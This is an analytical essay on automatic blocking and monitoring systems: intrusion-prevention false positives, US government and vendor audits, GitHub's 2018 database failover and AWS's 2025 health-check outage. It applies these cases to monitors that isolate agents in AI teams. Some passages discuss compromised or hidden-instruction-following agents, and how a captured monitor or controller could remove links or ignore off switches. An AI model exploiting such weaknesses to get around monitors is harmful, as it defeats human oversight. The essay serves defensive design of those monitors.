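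### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its prevention system blocks 99% of malicious connections and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it blocks 99 malicious connections and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its blocks are correct, although it classifies about 99.9% of all connections correctly.

The general formula is

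$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)},$$

where $b$ is the base rate (the share of connections that are malicious), $d$ is the share of malicious connections that the system detects, and $f$ is the false-positive rate. Here $b$ is 0.0001, $d$ is 0.99 and $f$ is 0.001. People who hear "99% detection" tend to forget $b$, a mistake that psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He argued that what limits an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, more than its ability to recognise attacks.

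The example supports his argument. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one correct block a day. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would prevent about 900 wrong blocks a day, and roughly half of the remaining blocks would be correct.

If the same system only raised alarms, analysts would receive about 1,100 a day. At five minutes each, that is 92 hours of work, enough for a dozen full-time people. An organisation that can't afford them has a strong reason to let the system block automatically. But automatic blocking produces just as many false alarms, and instead of taking up analysts' time, they make people's connections fail.

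The harm from a wrong block depends on what the system blocks. If it drops one connection by chance, the user's browser tries again and probably gets through. If it blocks the sender's address for an hour, 1,000 wrong blocks a day shut out about 42 harmless addresses at any moment, or about 1,000 if each block lasts a day. Blocking one address can also shut out a whole office whose staff share it.

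Real mistakes tend to repeat, although the calculation treats each one as independent. The USPS Office of Inspector General's audit *Security Information Management System* (2016) contains an extreme example. It analysed one quarter of the malware reports from the system that collects the US Postal Service's security events, and ten programs accounted for about 98% of them. Security managers already knew from earlier research that all but one of the ten were harmless, but they had not excluded those nine because they had other priorities. The system only monitored and did not block anything, so the false reports wasted attention without stopping anyone's work.

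Repeated mistakes are easier to fix than scattered ones, and a short list of exemptions would probably have removed most of the Postal Service's false reports. But if a blocking system makes the same mistake every time, trying again doesn't help, and a harmless program stops working until somebody intervenes. Perhaps managers would have acted sooner if staff had complained about broken programs. The false reports were easy to ignore, so they stayed in the system and would have carried over if anyone had later connected it to a firewall. Management agreed to the inspector general's recommendation to identify false positives regularly. FCW's *USPS flooded with false malware positives* quotes the service's security chief describing this as part of an overhaul due to finish by the end of 2016.

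### EINSTEIN, the US government's blocking system

The US government's civilian agencies share a system that detects and blocks intrusions, the National Cybersecurity Protection System, better known as EINSTEIN. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built it in stages. The first version, from 2003, recorded which addresses exchanged traffic and when. The second, from 2009, compared traffic with signatures and alerted DHS to matches. The third, from 2013, could also block traffic. DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the programme by the end of fiscal year 2014.

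*Information Security* (2016) is an audit of EINSTEIN by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. Between June 2014 and January 2016, the auditors compared EINSTEIN with federal guidance, including the NIST guide, interviewed officials and internet providers, and collected the warnings that DHS had sent to five agencies in one year. To judge detection, they checked how many of 489 vulnerabilities EINSTEIN's signatures covered. These vulnerabilities were published in 2014 and affected five common programs, such as Flash and Microsoft Office.

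The signatures covered 29 of the 489 flaws, or about 6%. DHS officials fairly objected that agencies had their own systems for common attacks, and that EINSTEIN was meant to counter hostile states, which often exploit unpublished flaws. The auditors also checked 12 advanced persistent threats, the skilled and patient attackers that states often employ, and found reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four. But EINSTEIN relied entirely on signatures, so it could not recognise an attack that nobody had yet described, a limitation that a system built against unpublished flaws should not have.

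Only five of the 23 agencies in the EINSTEIN programme were receiving its blocking service, which covered only e-mail and the look-ups that turn website names into addresses. Just one agency appeared to have fully adopted the e-mail part. Some of the obstacles were legal and technical, but DHS officials told GAO that agencies also worried about interference with essential services such as e-mail. DHS staff tried to reassure them. Figures on how often EINSTEIN blocked legitimate messages would have settled the matter better, but neither side seems to have had any.

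The audit's closest figure to an error rate is for warnings. The five agencies acknowledged receiving 56 warnings, and judged 31 of them timely and useful and seven to be false positives. One warning in eight was therefore false, compared with 91% of blocks in the example above. This comparison favors EINSTEIN because DHS analysts sent the warnings and had presumably weeded out many false alarms first, whereas automatic blocks get no such check. The figure also comes from a small sample and doesn't measure the share of harmless traffic that EINSTEIN flagged.

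DHS had three official measures of EINSTEIN's performance: the share of agencies' internet traffic that it monitored (88.5%), the share of detected incidents for which DHS warned the agency within 30 minutes (87.2%), and the share of known malicious traffic that it stopped from causing harm. Only the last was about blocking, and a system that blocked every e-mail would score 100% on it. GAO objected that this measure did not necessarily reflect how effective or efficient the blocking was. DHS agreed and said it was replacing the measure.

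DHS supplied indicators, such as the addresses of known attackers, to internet providers, which turned them into signatures and blocked matching traffic for agencies that had signed an agreement. This divided control over blocking among several parties, though DHS adopted the arrangement in 2012 mainly because its original plan, to put government equipment inside the providers' networks, cost too much. The division gave limited protection against DHS's own mistakes, since every provider that applied a bad indicator could have blocked the same legitimate mail.

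GAO has since closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented. DHS introduced new performance measures for fiscal year 2019, and GAO's example is the time taken to collect and connect detected events, which is another measure of speed. Federal News Network (2023) reported that DHS was splitting the programme. Detection and blocking would stay in the old programme for 2024, while analysis and information sharing would move to a new one, the Cyber Analytic and Data System. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 would give the old programme no operating money, according to the professional association AFCEA, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the request would also cut the new one by 55%. Although these are only proposals, they make a better audit of EINSTEIN's blocking unlikely.

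### A test of fifteen products

GAO examined one government system, mostly through documents and interviews. Route Fifty's *Intrusion protection systems* describes the results of a more direct test from late 2009, in which NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, attacked 15 intrusion prevention systems from seven manufacturers. NSS Labs ran 1,159 real exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws, against each product, once with the default or recommended settings and again after the manufacturer had tuned it.

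The best product stopped nearly 90% of the exploits, and the worst stopped 17.3%, letting about 960 through. NSS Labs found that manufacturers had overstated performance by 12% to 50%. Tuning improved the results by 18% on average and by as much as 44%. This supports Scarfone and Mell's advice to tune before blocking, although the manufacturers' engineers did the tuning, so an ordinary buyer might gain less.

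These results don't show whether the best product was the safest to install. A product can stop more exploits by blocking more of everything, so tuning may have improved catch rates partly by blocking more legitimate traffic. Route Fifty explains the danger of interrupting legitimate traffic but gives no false-positive rate for any product. NSS Labs charged $2,500 for its full report. The products are also long out of date, so their catch rates don't indicate how well current ones perform. The variation in those rates is still useful because it shows that buyers who knew only that a product was an "intrusion prevention system" knew very little about it.

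### Blocks that an attacker causes on purpose

The wrong blocks described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately by forging addresses. The sender of a packet fills in the source address and can put somebody else's. Any reply then goes to the real owner of that address, so forgery works for a message that needs no answer but doesn't work well for a conversation.

If an intrusion prevention system blocks an address after one hostile packet, an outsider can make it block a customer, a supplier or the organisation's own mail provider by sending an obvious attack that carries that party's address. This is capture through false observations. A more accurate detector would not prevent it, because the packet really is hostile. The attacker needs no access to the monitor, unlike the attackers who took over Cisco's network controllers in 2026.

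The simplest precaution is to drop the hostile packet without blocking its supposed sender, so that an attacker gains nothing by forging the sender's address. However, a real attacker can then keep trying from the same address until something gets through. A compromise is to block an address only after a complete exchange of messages, which shows that someone at that address is really taking part.

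Blocks can also expire. Scarfone and Mell describe lists that temporarily bar recently detected sources. Expiry works well against accidental blocks because it ends them even if nobody notices. It is less effective against a determined attacker who forges packets. If each block lasts an hour, one forged packet an hour is enough to keep the victim out.

Organisations can protect important addresses, such as their mail provider's, with a whitelist, a list of parties the system treats as harmless. This prevents a forger from cutting off the mail provider, but it also gives the forger an address that the system trusts. Scarfone and Mell say that administrators typically limit each exemption, for example to one kind of traffic, and recommend checking the entries regularly. Exempting an address from automatic isolation is safer than exempting it from inspection, because the system can still drop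 a hostile packet that carries the mail provider's address without barring the provider.

Aggarwal, Zamani and Christodorescu (2017), in *REMOTEGATE*, propose limiting who may request a block. In their design, a server under attack can request that a gateway near the attacker, possibly owned by another company, filter out the hostile traffic before it crosses the internet. The server sends examples of the attack, and the gateway creates a rule that fits both the examples and its existing rules. The server pays according to the rule's accuracy, plus a periodic fee that gives the gateway's owner a reason to keep the rule in place. A separate check tests whether the source addresses in the examples are genuine.

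A gateway that accepts instructions from unknown parties is an obvious target for attack. Aggarwal and colleagues list the dangers, including requests that cut a local network off from services it needs. Their main safeguard is that a new rule may affect only traffic addressed to the server that requested it. In the notation for AI teams, party $j$ may request the removal of $(i,j)$, the link from $i$ to $j$, but not of $(i,k)$, a link from $i$ to another party. A dishonest party can therefore block only messages sent to itself.

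This rule would greatly reduce what three compromised agents could do with G-Safeguard's detector in the fully connected team of eight. Of the honest agents' 35 outgoing links, they could remove only the 15 that lead to compromised agents, so the honest agents could still write to one another. The rule protects a star much less, because if the hub refuses messages from the seven outer agents, none of them can reach any of the others.

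The rule also removes much of the reason for having a monitor, because the recipient has to recognise the attack before it can ask for protection. An AI agent that has already accepted a hidden instruction will not ask. A monitor that can see the whole team might catch what the recipient missed. REMOTEGATE is a proposal, and Aggarwal and colleagues assume that the attacker is not working with the gateway's owner. They leave building a secure version to future work.

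### The missing count of harm

GAO measured coverage, adoption and the usefulness of warnings, while NSS Labs measured exploits stopped. The Postal Service's inspector general counted false alarms, but in a system that couldn't block. None of these audits reports how many legitimate messages a prevention system stopped, how long the blocks lasted or how many people they affected. They therefore can't show whether automatic blocking does more good than harm, even for the systems they examined.

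These systems are hard to audit partly because wrong blocks are hard to notice. When an e-mail doesn't arrive, the recipient usually doesn't know that anyone sent it. A customer who can't open a website may blame the website and go elsewhere. Complaints therefore undercount mistakes, and an organisation that receives few complaints may conclude that its system is accurate. Scarfone and Mell also point out that these products have no standard test method or set of tests. Attacks are easy to collect and replay, but the variety of harmless traffic on a real network is much harder to imitate.

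An organisation could still make a useful estimate of how often its blocks are correct from its own records. In the example with about 1,100 blocks a day, checking a random sample of 200 would give the share of correct blocks to within about four percentage points. At five minutes each, that takes about 17 hours. The organisation could run the same check in simulation mode before turning blocking on. It would have to sample from the blocks rather than from complaints, because complaints leave out everyone who never found out about a block. For each wrong block, it would also need to record how long the block lasted and who depended on the connection.

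## The GitHub outage of 2018, when failover software rearranged the databases

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, is one of the few organisations to have published what happened after an automatic monitor made a harmful change. In October 2018, its monitoring software responded to a broken network connection by moving the site's main databases to the other side of the United States. The connection was down for 43 seconds, but GitHub needed just over 24 hours to restore normal service.

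### Primaries, replicas and Orchestrator

GitHub stores most information other than code, including comments, accounts and permissions, in MySQL databases. Each database runs on a cluster of servers. One server, the primary, accepts writes (changes to the data). The others, called replicas, copy each change from the primary and handle most requests to read data. If the primary fails, nobody can post a comment or create a project until another server replaces it.

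GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to automate this replacement, or failover. *Orchestrator at GitHub* (GitHub, 2016) explained that GitHub wanted a new primary within 30 seconds, so waking an engineer took too long. By June 2018, most failovers took 10 to 13 seconds, according to *MySQL High Availability at GitHub* (GitHub, 2018).

In a cluster, the primary streams changes to the replicas, and applications send their writes to the primary. A failover changes both kinds of connection. Orchestrator promotes a replica to primary, attaches the remaining replicas to it and publishes its address. Relay programs in each data centre then send all writes to that address. The process needs no action from the old primary, because it may have crashed, so Orchestrator can also replace a primary that still works.

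A simple monitor sends the primary a test request and declares it dead after several failures, so a network fault near the monitor can look like a dead primary. Orchestrator also checks the replicas. If it can't reach the primary but the replicas are still receiving changes, it does nothing. If the replicas have lost contact too, it starts a failover. GitHub tested Orchestrator's failure detection for a few months before letting it start failovers, much as Scarfone and Mell advise for intrusion prevention. In June 2018, GitHub reported seeing no false positives.

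A single copy of Orchestrator could itself crash or lose its connection, so GitHub ran several copies, called nodes, in different places. The nodes used Raft, a protocol by which they elect a leader, and only the leader could run failovers. To win, a node needs votes from a majority of all $n$ nodes, including any it can't reach:

$$q = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$$

A leader needs votes from a majority of the nodes, such as two out of three or three out of five. If a majority is $q$ of $n$ nodes, then $2q$ is greater than $n$, so any two majorities share at least one node. Each node votes only once per election, so two nodes can't both win. If a network fault splits the nodes into groups, at most one group can elect a leader.

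*orchestrator/raft* (2017), the announcement of this feature, advises a company with two data centres to put one node in each and a third in a public cloud to break ties. It also describes a failure that happened to GitHub fourteen months later. If one data centre lost all contact with the outside, its primary would appear to be working normally from the node inside but dead from the nodes outside. Only the outside nodes would have a majority, so one of them would become leader and promote a new primary elsewhere.

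### Forty-three seconds and the day after

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, routine work to replace failing optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast and its network hub there. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis*, the active node of Orchestrator, the failover software, was in that data centre and gave up its leadership. The nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority without it and began moving the primary databases to the West Coast. When the connection came back, applications in the East immediately started sending their writes to the West Coast.

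The old primaries in the East still held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West. One of the busiest clusters had 954 such writes. A primary normally waited up to half a second for a replica in the same data centre to receive each change. It did not wait for distant replicas, because guaranteeing that no writes would be lost if a whole data centre failed was impractical.

Alarms began at 22:54, and by 23:02 engineers had found that many clusters were in an unexpected state. Orchestrator's record of the topology listed only West Coast servers. At 23:13, GitHub called in more database engineers, who looked for a way to make the East Coast servers primary again. But by then the West Coast servers had accepted so many new writes that GitHub decided to keep those writes and rebuild the East Coast databases from backups. It also paused automatic notifications to other companies'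 software and builds of the websites it hosts, which would have created more data.

GitHub made backups every four hours and tested restoring them every day, but it had never needed to rebuild a whole cluster from one. It stored the backups remotely, and copying and loading several terabytes took hours. All the primaries were back in the East by 11:12 the next morning, but many replicas were still hours behind, so visitors could see old or new data depending on which server answered them. As people in Europe and America started work, their writes made the replicas fall further behind, until GitHub added more servers to share the load.

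The replicas had caught up by 16:24. GitHub then processed more than five million queued notifications and 80,000 website builds, finishing at 23:03, 24 hours and 11 minutes after the break. Its software had discarded about 200,000 notifications that had waited too long. GitHub reported that it ultimately lost no user data, although it was still reconciling some of the East Coast writes by hand a week later.

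### Why GitHub could not simply switch back

Orchestrator could have changed the links back in seconds, but the two coasts now held different data. Both had the history from before the break, and each had also accepted writes that the other lacked. Making the East primary again would have dropped the West's writes from the live site, and staying with the West left out the East's.

Combining the two sets of writes is hard because each coast made its changes without having the other's. For example, the East Coast database might assign the number 501 to a new comment just before the failover, and the West Coast database might assign the same number to a different comment just after it. Neither database can copy the other's comment without overwriting or renumbering one of them, and other records may already refer to comment 501.

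GitHub had a serious mismatch of this kind in 2012. *GitHub availability this week* (GitHub, 2012) describes how the company's earlier failover software promoted an out-of-date server, which numbered new records in a way that did not match a second data store. As a result, some projects created in that period had the wrong routes, and outsiders could open 16 private projects for seven minutes.

In 2018, reversing the failover would have meant setting aside more writes with every minute that passed. The cluster with 954 stranded writes had accepted them in at most 43 seconds, or at least 22 per second. At that rate, $W$ would have reached about 1,300 writes after one minute and 40,000 after half an hour. An engineer who responded to the first alarm at 22:54 would already have had to set aside more writes to switch back than the failover had stranded.

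Keeping $W$ protected the data but left the site unusable for many people. GitHub's applications ran in the East, and most of their database calls now had to cross the country, which added more delay than the applications could handle. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a page needs 20 calls, one after another. At half a millisecond each within one building, they take a hundredth of a second in total, but at 60 milliseconds each across the country, they take 1.2 seconds.

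A team of AI agents could have the same problem. If a monitor replaced the coder for a minute, and both the old and new coders changed the program during that time, restoring the old links would still leave two versions of the code to merge.

### What the vote decided

GitHub wrote that Orchestrator's actions "behaved as configured", and no attacker was involved. The design that GitHub had published four months earlier called for moving a primary out of an isolated data centre. GitHub also warned at the time that applications inside that data centre could keep writing to the old primary, and it was working on a way to shut such a primary down. The company had therefore foreseen the conflicting writes, but it had not prepared its applications to use databases on the other side of the country.

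Orchestrator had no information about what the applications needed. Noach, who wrote Orchestrator, points out in *Orchestrator failure detection and recovery* that the program can observe how clusters are arranged but not how they should be arranged. People have to specify the intended arrangement through settings, and GitHub's settings did not stop Orchestrator from moving a primary far from the applications that used it.

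The vote worked as intended. The isolated node stepped down, so two leaders did not order conflicting failovers. GitHub's earlier software had failed to provide this valuable protection. In the 2012 incident, a crash split a cluster of three servers into two groups, and both tried to choose a primary even though GitHub had configured the software to require a majority.

But Raft's vote settles only which node may act, and the winner can still make a harmful change. GitHub could have required the nodes to vote on each failover as well, which would help against random mistakes. If each of three nodes wrongly reports a dead primary 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is

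$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. In 2018, however, the two outside nodes were not making independent judgements. They had the same rules for failover, and the same broken connection hid the main data centre from both. Adding more outside nodes would only have produced more votes for the same failover. Three copies of one AI model would probably also share many mistakes if they voted on whether to isolate an agent. Nor does Raft protect against capture, because it assumes that nodes may crash or lose contact but will not lie. An attacker who controlled the leader could order a failover that nobody needed.

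More than a year before the outage, *What's so complicated about a master failover?* (2017) described a working primary that a network fault separates from most of its replicas, and asked, "Is this a question of majority?" The 2018 outage suggests that it often isn't, because the West Coast and the cloud had two of the three votes but the applications were in the East.

### A ban on promotion across regions

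After the outage, GitHub configured Orchestrator not to promote a primary in a different region. Failover within a region stayed automatic because GitHub considered it generally safe. If this rule had been in place in October 2018, the broken connection would probably have disrupted the site for about a minute, and the West Coast replicas would then have copied the writes they had missed.

The ban can delay recovery when a whole region fails. If a power cut shuts down the East Coast data centre, Orchestrator can't switch to a replacement in the West, and nobody can write to the databases until people intervene. GitHub had adopted its June 2018 design partly to avoid that delay.

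Even so, GitHub lost less than it seems by giving up automatic failover across regions, because a primary on the West Coast was of little use while the applications depended on nearby databases in the East. If the East Coast data centre had failed completely, the applications there would have stopped too. Such failover becomes much more useful once the applications can also run in the second region, and GitHub was already working on serving its site from several data centres at once.

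A rough calculation also supports the ban. Engineers needed about 20 minutes in 2018 to understand what had happened, so suppose that waiting for people adds half an hour to a real regional failure. The unnecessary move that year led to 24 hours of poor service. If an hour of poor service does a quarter of the harm of an hour without any writes, one unnecessary move does as much harm as 12 half-hour delays. The ban is therefore worthwhile unless real regional failures are at least 12 times as common as short breaks that would trigger a move, which seems very unlikely.

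GitHub could instead have made Orchestrator wait two minutes before moving a primary to another region. That would have prevented the 2018 outage, but a three-minute break would still have caused one like it. A ban on automatic moves is safer, as long as people can still order a move themselves. *What's so complicated about a master failover?* argues that failover tools must always allow this, even when the software detects nothing wrong. It also mentions a large Orchestrator user that, unlike GitHub, preferred to respond to the failure of one primary by promoting a server in another data centre and then moving all its other primaries there too. This policy can make sense if the applications can move with the databases.

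A ban can also block a legitimate change if the software applies it at the wrong point. In *graceful-takeover-auto switchover failed*, a proposed correction to Orchestrator, a user describes turning on the setting that prevents failover between data centres and then asking Orchestrator to switch primaries. Orchestrator kept selecting a server in the other data centre, which the setting barred, so the switch failed. The user's correction applies the setting while Orchestrator is choosing the server. This is one person's experience, but it is a good reason to test a new limit with a planned switch before an emergency.

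GitHub has changed its mind before about how much to automate. After the 2012 outages, it allowed only its staff to start a failover of the main database, because the software had carried out failovers that any of them would have refused. By 2016 it had made failover automatic again. As of August 2026, surviving the loss of a region was still a goal. In its availability report for July, GitHub (2026) said that a second region in Microsoft's Azure cloud would provide the foundation for it.

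Automatic failovers have continued to leave GitHub with arrangements that do not work. On 5 March 2026, a failover in Redis, another kind of data store, "performed as expected", according to GitHub's *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*, but a hidden configuration fault left the cluster with no primary that could accept writes. On 23 September, failed maintenance triggered an emergency failover, after which several replicas could not resume copying. Errors lasted about three hours and full recovery took 21 hours, according to GitHub's summary, which is reproduced in *Quick thoughts on GitHub's Sept 23 incident* (Hochstein, 2026).

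Leaving failover to people does not guarantee success either. GitHub (2026) reported that on 20 August its engineers tried to move a cloud database out of a failing region, but a storage setting kept their first attempts from taking effect. A planned move had gone better nine days earlier, when GitHub ran a production MySQL primary from Azure for the first time, without affecting customers.

Banning failover across regions limits where software can move a primary database, but not how much it can change at once. On 19 July 2026, a GitHub program that configures internal address lookups received incomplete data and reconfigured servers across the company, so some services could no longer find one another. GitHub then made the program reject incomplete data and keep the last working configuration. GitHub also blocked large destructive changes, a safeguard similar to a removal cap.

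## The Amazon outage of 2025, when health checks removed working capacity

On 20 October 2025, monitoring software at Amazon removed working servers from service, restored them and removed them again. Unlike GitHub's failover software, which had made one harmful move, Amazon's kept making changes for about four hours, until engineers turned off the automatic removals.

The servers belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, databases and other services. The whole disruption affected the Northern Virginia region from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit had trouble. CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) cites Reuters as calling the outage the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

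A load balancer spreads incoming requests over a group of servers. A monitor regularly runs a test, called a health check, on each server to find out whether it still works. The load balancer stops sending requests to any server that fails its health checks.

### The empty address record

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly lists the load balancers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. That night, one Enactor fell far behind. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force only once, before it started work, and the check was out of date by the time it applied the plan. It applied this old plan just as another Enactor was deleting old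 plans, and the deletion left DynamoDB's regional name with no addresses.

The Enactors could not repair the record. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each update also wrote a second record, which pointed to the previous plan so that operators could go back to it. Once the current plan was gone, the Enactors had nothing to write in that second record, so every further update failed. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m.

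By then, the system that starts new servers had failed too, because it needed DynamoDB to keep track of Amazon's physical machines. Engineers got it working again by 5:28 a.m. But the system that sends each new server its network settings now had a long backlog, so new servers started up before they could communicate properly.

### Working servers that failed their checks

AWS's Network Load Balancer has a separate health check system that tests the load balancer's own machines, called nodes, and removes any that fail. From 5:30 a.m., this system brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the node and the servers behind it were working, and the next check might succeed. The system took an address out of DNS after each failure and put it back after each success.

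AWS's account does not make clear whether the new servers were receiving the checks or sending them. Either way, as with GitHub's databases, a failed check did not prove that the server was broken.

The constant switching between failure and success gave the health-check system extra work, which delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover between availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a region. For load balancers that used several zones, the failover took even more capacity out of service. Customers got connection errors when the remaining capacity could not carry an application's traffic.

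In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, another talk transcribed by Kazuya, Felipe da Silva, who works on load balancing at AWS, advises customers to keep enough spare capacity to lose one zone. In an application with three equal zones, each must be able to carry half the traffic, so that two can carry all of it if the third fails. But if mistaken checks remove two zones, the remaining one receives twice as much traffic as it can handle. Spare capacity for one real failure gives little protection against mistaken checks that remove several zones for the same reason. Shared health-check systems are a form of oversight concentration, and *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists them among the components that can disrupt a whole region, however well engineers have designed each service.

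Some removals were also hard to reverse. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks caused software to shut down servers that Lambda, a service for running customers' programs, needed for its own work. Lambda could not easily replace them because new servers were still hard to start. It did not have enough capacity again until 11:27 a.m., nearly two hours after engineers had stopped the mistaken removals. Redshift, a service for analysing data, had a similar problem without any failed health checks. It automatically started replacing servers whose credentials had expired but could not get new servers, and the last affected customers waited until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. A monitor that replaces AI agents should therefore confirm that a substitute is ready before it shuts down the original.

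### Turning off the automatic removals

AWS detected the failing health checks at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled the load balancer's automatic failovers, which let all the healthy nodes and servers return to service. AWS says this ended the extra connection errors, but it also says the load balancer disruption ended at 2:09 p.m., when engineers turned automatic failover back on. The harm probably ended closer to the earlier time, because the service that issues temporary credentials had recovered from the health-check failures by 9:59 a.m.

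The load balancers had no automatic failover for four and a half hours. If a zone had really failed in that time, it would have kept receiving traffic until somebody noticed. AWS reports no such failure, and the risk was well worth taking because the monitor was causing the errors.

The off switch worked even though the health-check system was overloaded. Any monitor that can isolate members needs an off switch that works independently of the monitor. A stop command queued behind thousands of delayed health checks would arrive too late, and a monitor controlled by an attacker might ignore it.

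The DynamoDB repair was harder because it lacked this independence. According to Howard, the team had practised for a stalled update, but many of its repair tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken. Engineers could have restored the addresses without those tools, but fixing some of the tools first was quicker. They had identified the fault by 12:38 a.m., and the repair took another hour and 47 minutes.

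An off switch also works only if people know when to use it. Engineers disabled the failovers two hours and 44 minutes after AWS first detected the problem. Howard says the cause can be hard to find in such an outage. His team received hundreds of alarms and took about 15 minutes to pick out one that pointed directly at the DNS fault.

Turning off a monitor can also either reverse its earlier actions or leave them in place. Turning off the load balancer's failovers put the removed servers back. The DynamoDB team instead froze its DNS automation worldwide, which left the existing addresses in place, and had a corrected version running in every region by 28 October. Freezing worked well there because the addresses were correct by then and DynamoDB rarely needs extra capacity quickly. But if engineers had frozen the load balancers, every server that had just failed a check would have stayed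 out of service. The designers of a monitor for AI agents have to decide in advance whether turning it off also reconnects the agents it has isolated. Reconnecting them would quickly undo false positives but also readmit any compromised agents.

### A cap on removals

AWS promised to add a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. This is a removal cap, a fixed limit on how much of a system an automatic mechanism may disconnect at once. Having the monitor wait until a new server has its network settings would also prevent this particular mistake, but a cap is more broadly useful because it limits the damage from unforeseen mistakes.

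Suppose a load balancer has $N$ servers, $F$ of them fail their checks, and the cap is a share $c$ of the total. The number it removes is

$$r = \min(F,\ cN).$$

A 10% cap on 100 servers limits removals to ten. If the monitor wrongly marks all 100 as broken, 90 keep serving. But if 30 are broken, 20 of those stay connected. The load balancer then sends about 22% of requests to broken servers, compared with 30% without a monitor, so the cap removes most of the monitor's benefit in a large failure.

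AWS already had a safeguard against removing every server. According to AWS, if every server in every zone fails its health checks, the load balancer sends traffic to all of them, which engineers call failing open. Amazon's DNS service has a similar rule, and AWS explains that an application can fail its health checks while still responding to users. The table compares the fail-open rule with a cap.

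| Result of the health checks | No limit | Fail open only if all fail | 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 servers fail by mistake | 0 connected | 100 connected | 90 connected |
| 99 servers fail by mistake | 1 connected | 1 connected | 90 connected |
| 30 servers fail because they are broken | 70 connected, all working | 70 connected, all working | 90 connected, 20 of them broken |

Failing open is better than a cap when every check fails, but a single successful check prevents it. In October, the results kept changing, so some machines were probably passing at any given moment. AWS's *Update the target group health settings for your Network Load Balancer* describes how customers can make a load balancer fail open sooner by setting a minimum number of healthy servers. However, Da Silva warns that a load balancer already failing open can't move traffic away from a real failure.

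Failing open may not help when a system returns wrong answers. Another AWS system, the company's support site, was supposed to bypass its account lookup service if that service failed. During the outage, the service returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

A sensible cap is the system's spare capacity. If the traffic needs 85 of the 100 servers, a cap of 15 ensures that mistaken removals alone cannot overload the rest. When the monitor reaches the cap, it should alert a person, who can approve more removals if the failure is real.

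The cap must limit the total removed as well as the speed of removal. AWS's summary gives no figure for the promised limit and does not specify how the limit applies to repeated removals. If a monitor could remove another 10 of the 100 servers every ten minutes, it could disconnect them all in under two hours. The mistaken removals in October lasted about four hours.

### Limits on rewiring in teams of AI agents

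Researchers have put similar limits on programs that reorganise teams of AI agents, although to improve the teams' work rather than to oversee them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TacoMAS*, use a language model as a controller that can replace agents and change the links between them while the team works on a task. Every $K$ rounds, if the team's answer is not yet good enough, the controller may make a limited set of changes:

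$$T_{t+K} = T_t \oplus \Delta T, \qquad |\Delta V| \le B_V, \qquad |\Delta E| \le B_E$$

Here $T_t$ is the topology at round $t$, $\Delta T$ is the set of changes, and $\oplus$ means applying them. $\Delta V$ is the set of changes to the membership, and $\Delta E$ is the set of changes to the links. The budgets $B_V$ and $B_E$ limit how much of each the controller may change in one update. By default, it can replace two agents and change four links every two rounds, in a team that starts with five agents.

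Xu and colleagues use these budgets because agents adapt to their teammates, and a sudden reorganisation could undo this. In their tests, changing the topology too often made teams unstable, while never changing it kept agents from specialising. On questions about company finances, TacoMAS scored 76.7%, against 53.9% for the best alternative. But the experiments varied how often the controller made changes, not how many it could make, so they do not show how much the budgets help.

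These budgets are a loose safeguard. Two agents are 40% of a team of five. The controller's instructions forbid it to delete the agent that gives the final answer, but it could replace the other four in two updates. The mathematical argument that the team settles into a good arrangement depends on each set of changes being more likely to help than to harm. An attacker who took over the controller could make every change harmful, and the budgets would only slow the damage.

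Percentage caps don't work well for small teams either. A 10% cap on a team of five agents allows the removal of half an agent, so the monitor could never remove anyone. Counting agents also ignores their positions, though silencing the hub of a star network does more harm than silencing an outer agent. When agents have different jobs, it is more useful to protect particular members, as TacoMAS does with the agent that gives the final answer. That protection should be in ordinary code, because a language model can ignore its instructions.

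*MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed topology before a team of agents adopts it. After the agents' first attempt at a task, one language model looks for signs of poor teamwork, such as two agents making the same change twice. If it recommends a repair, another model usually proposes up to three operations, such as adding an agent or removing a link. Ordinary code applies them to a copy of the topology and checks, for example, that each agent belongs to only one group and that the team has no more than ten agents. If the copy fails these checks, the code rejects the proposal and either tries one simpler change or leaves the team as it was. MANTA allows only one repair per task.

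Working on a copy keeps a badly formed proposal from breaking a team that still works. But the checks cover only the new team's structure, not whether the change is wise, so they would accept a well-formed proposal to remove the only link that carries an important piece of evidence.

MANTA's most common change is also exempt from the three-operation limit. When a task depends heavily on searching for information, a fixed rule replaces the entire team with the agent that has made the most searches. This accounted for 68 of the 162 operations in the experiments. The change is less destructive than it sounds, because the remaining agent can still read everything the team found. But a cap on removals offers little protection if it exempts the largest ones.

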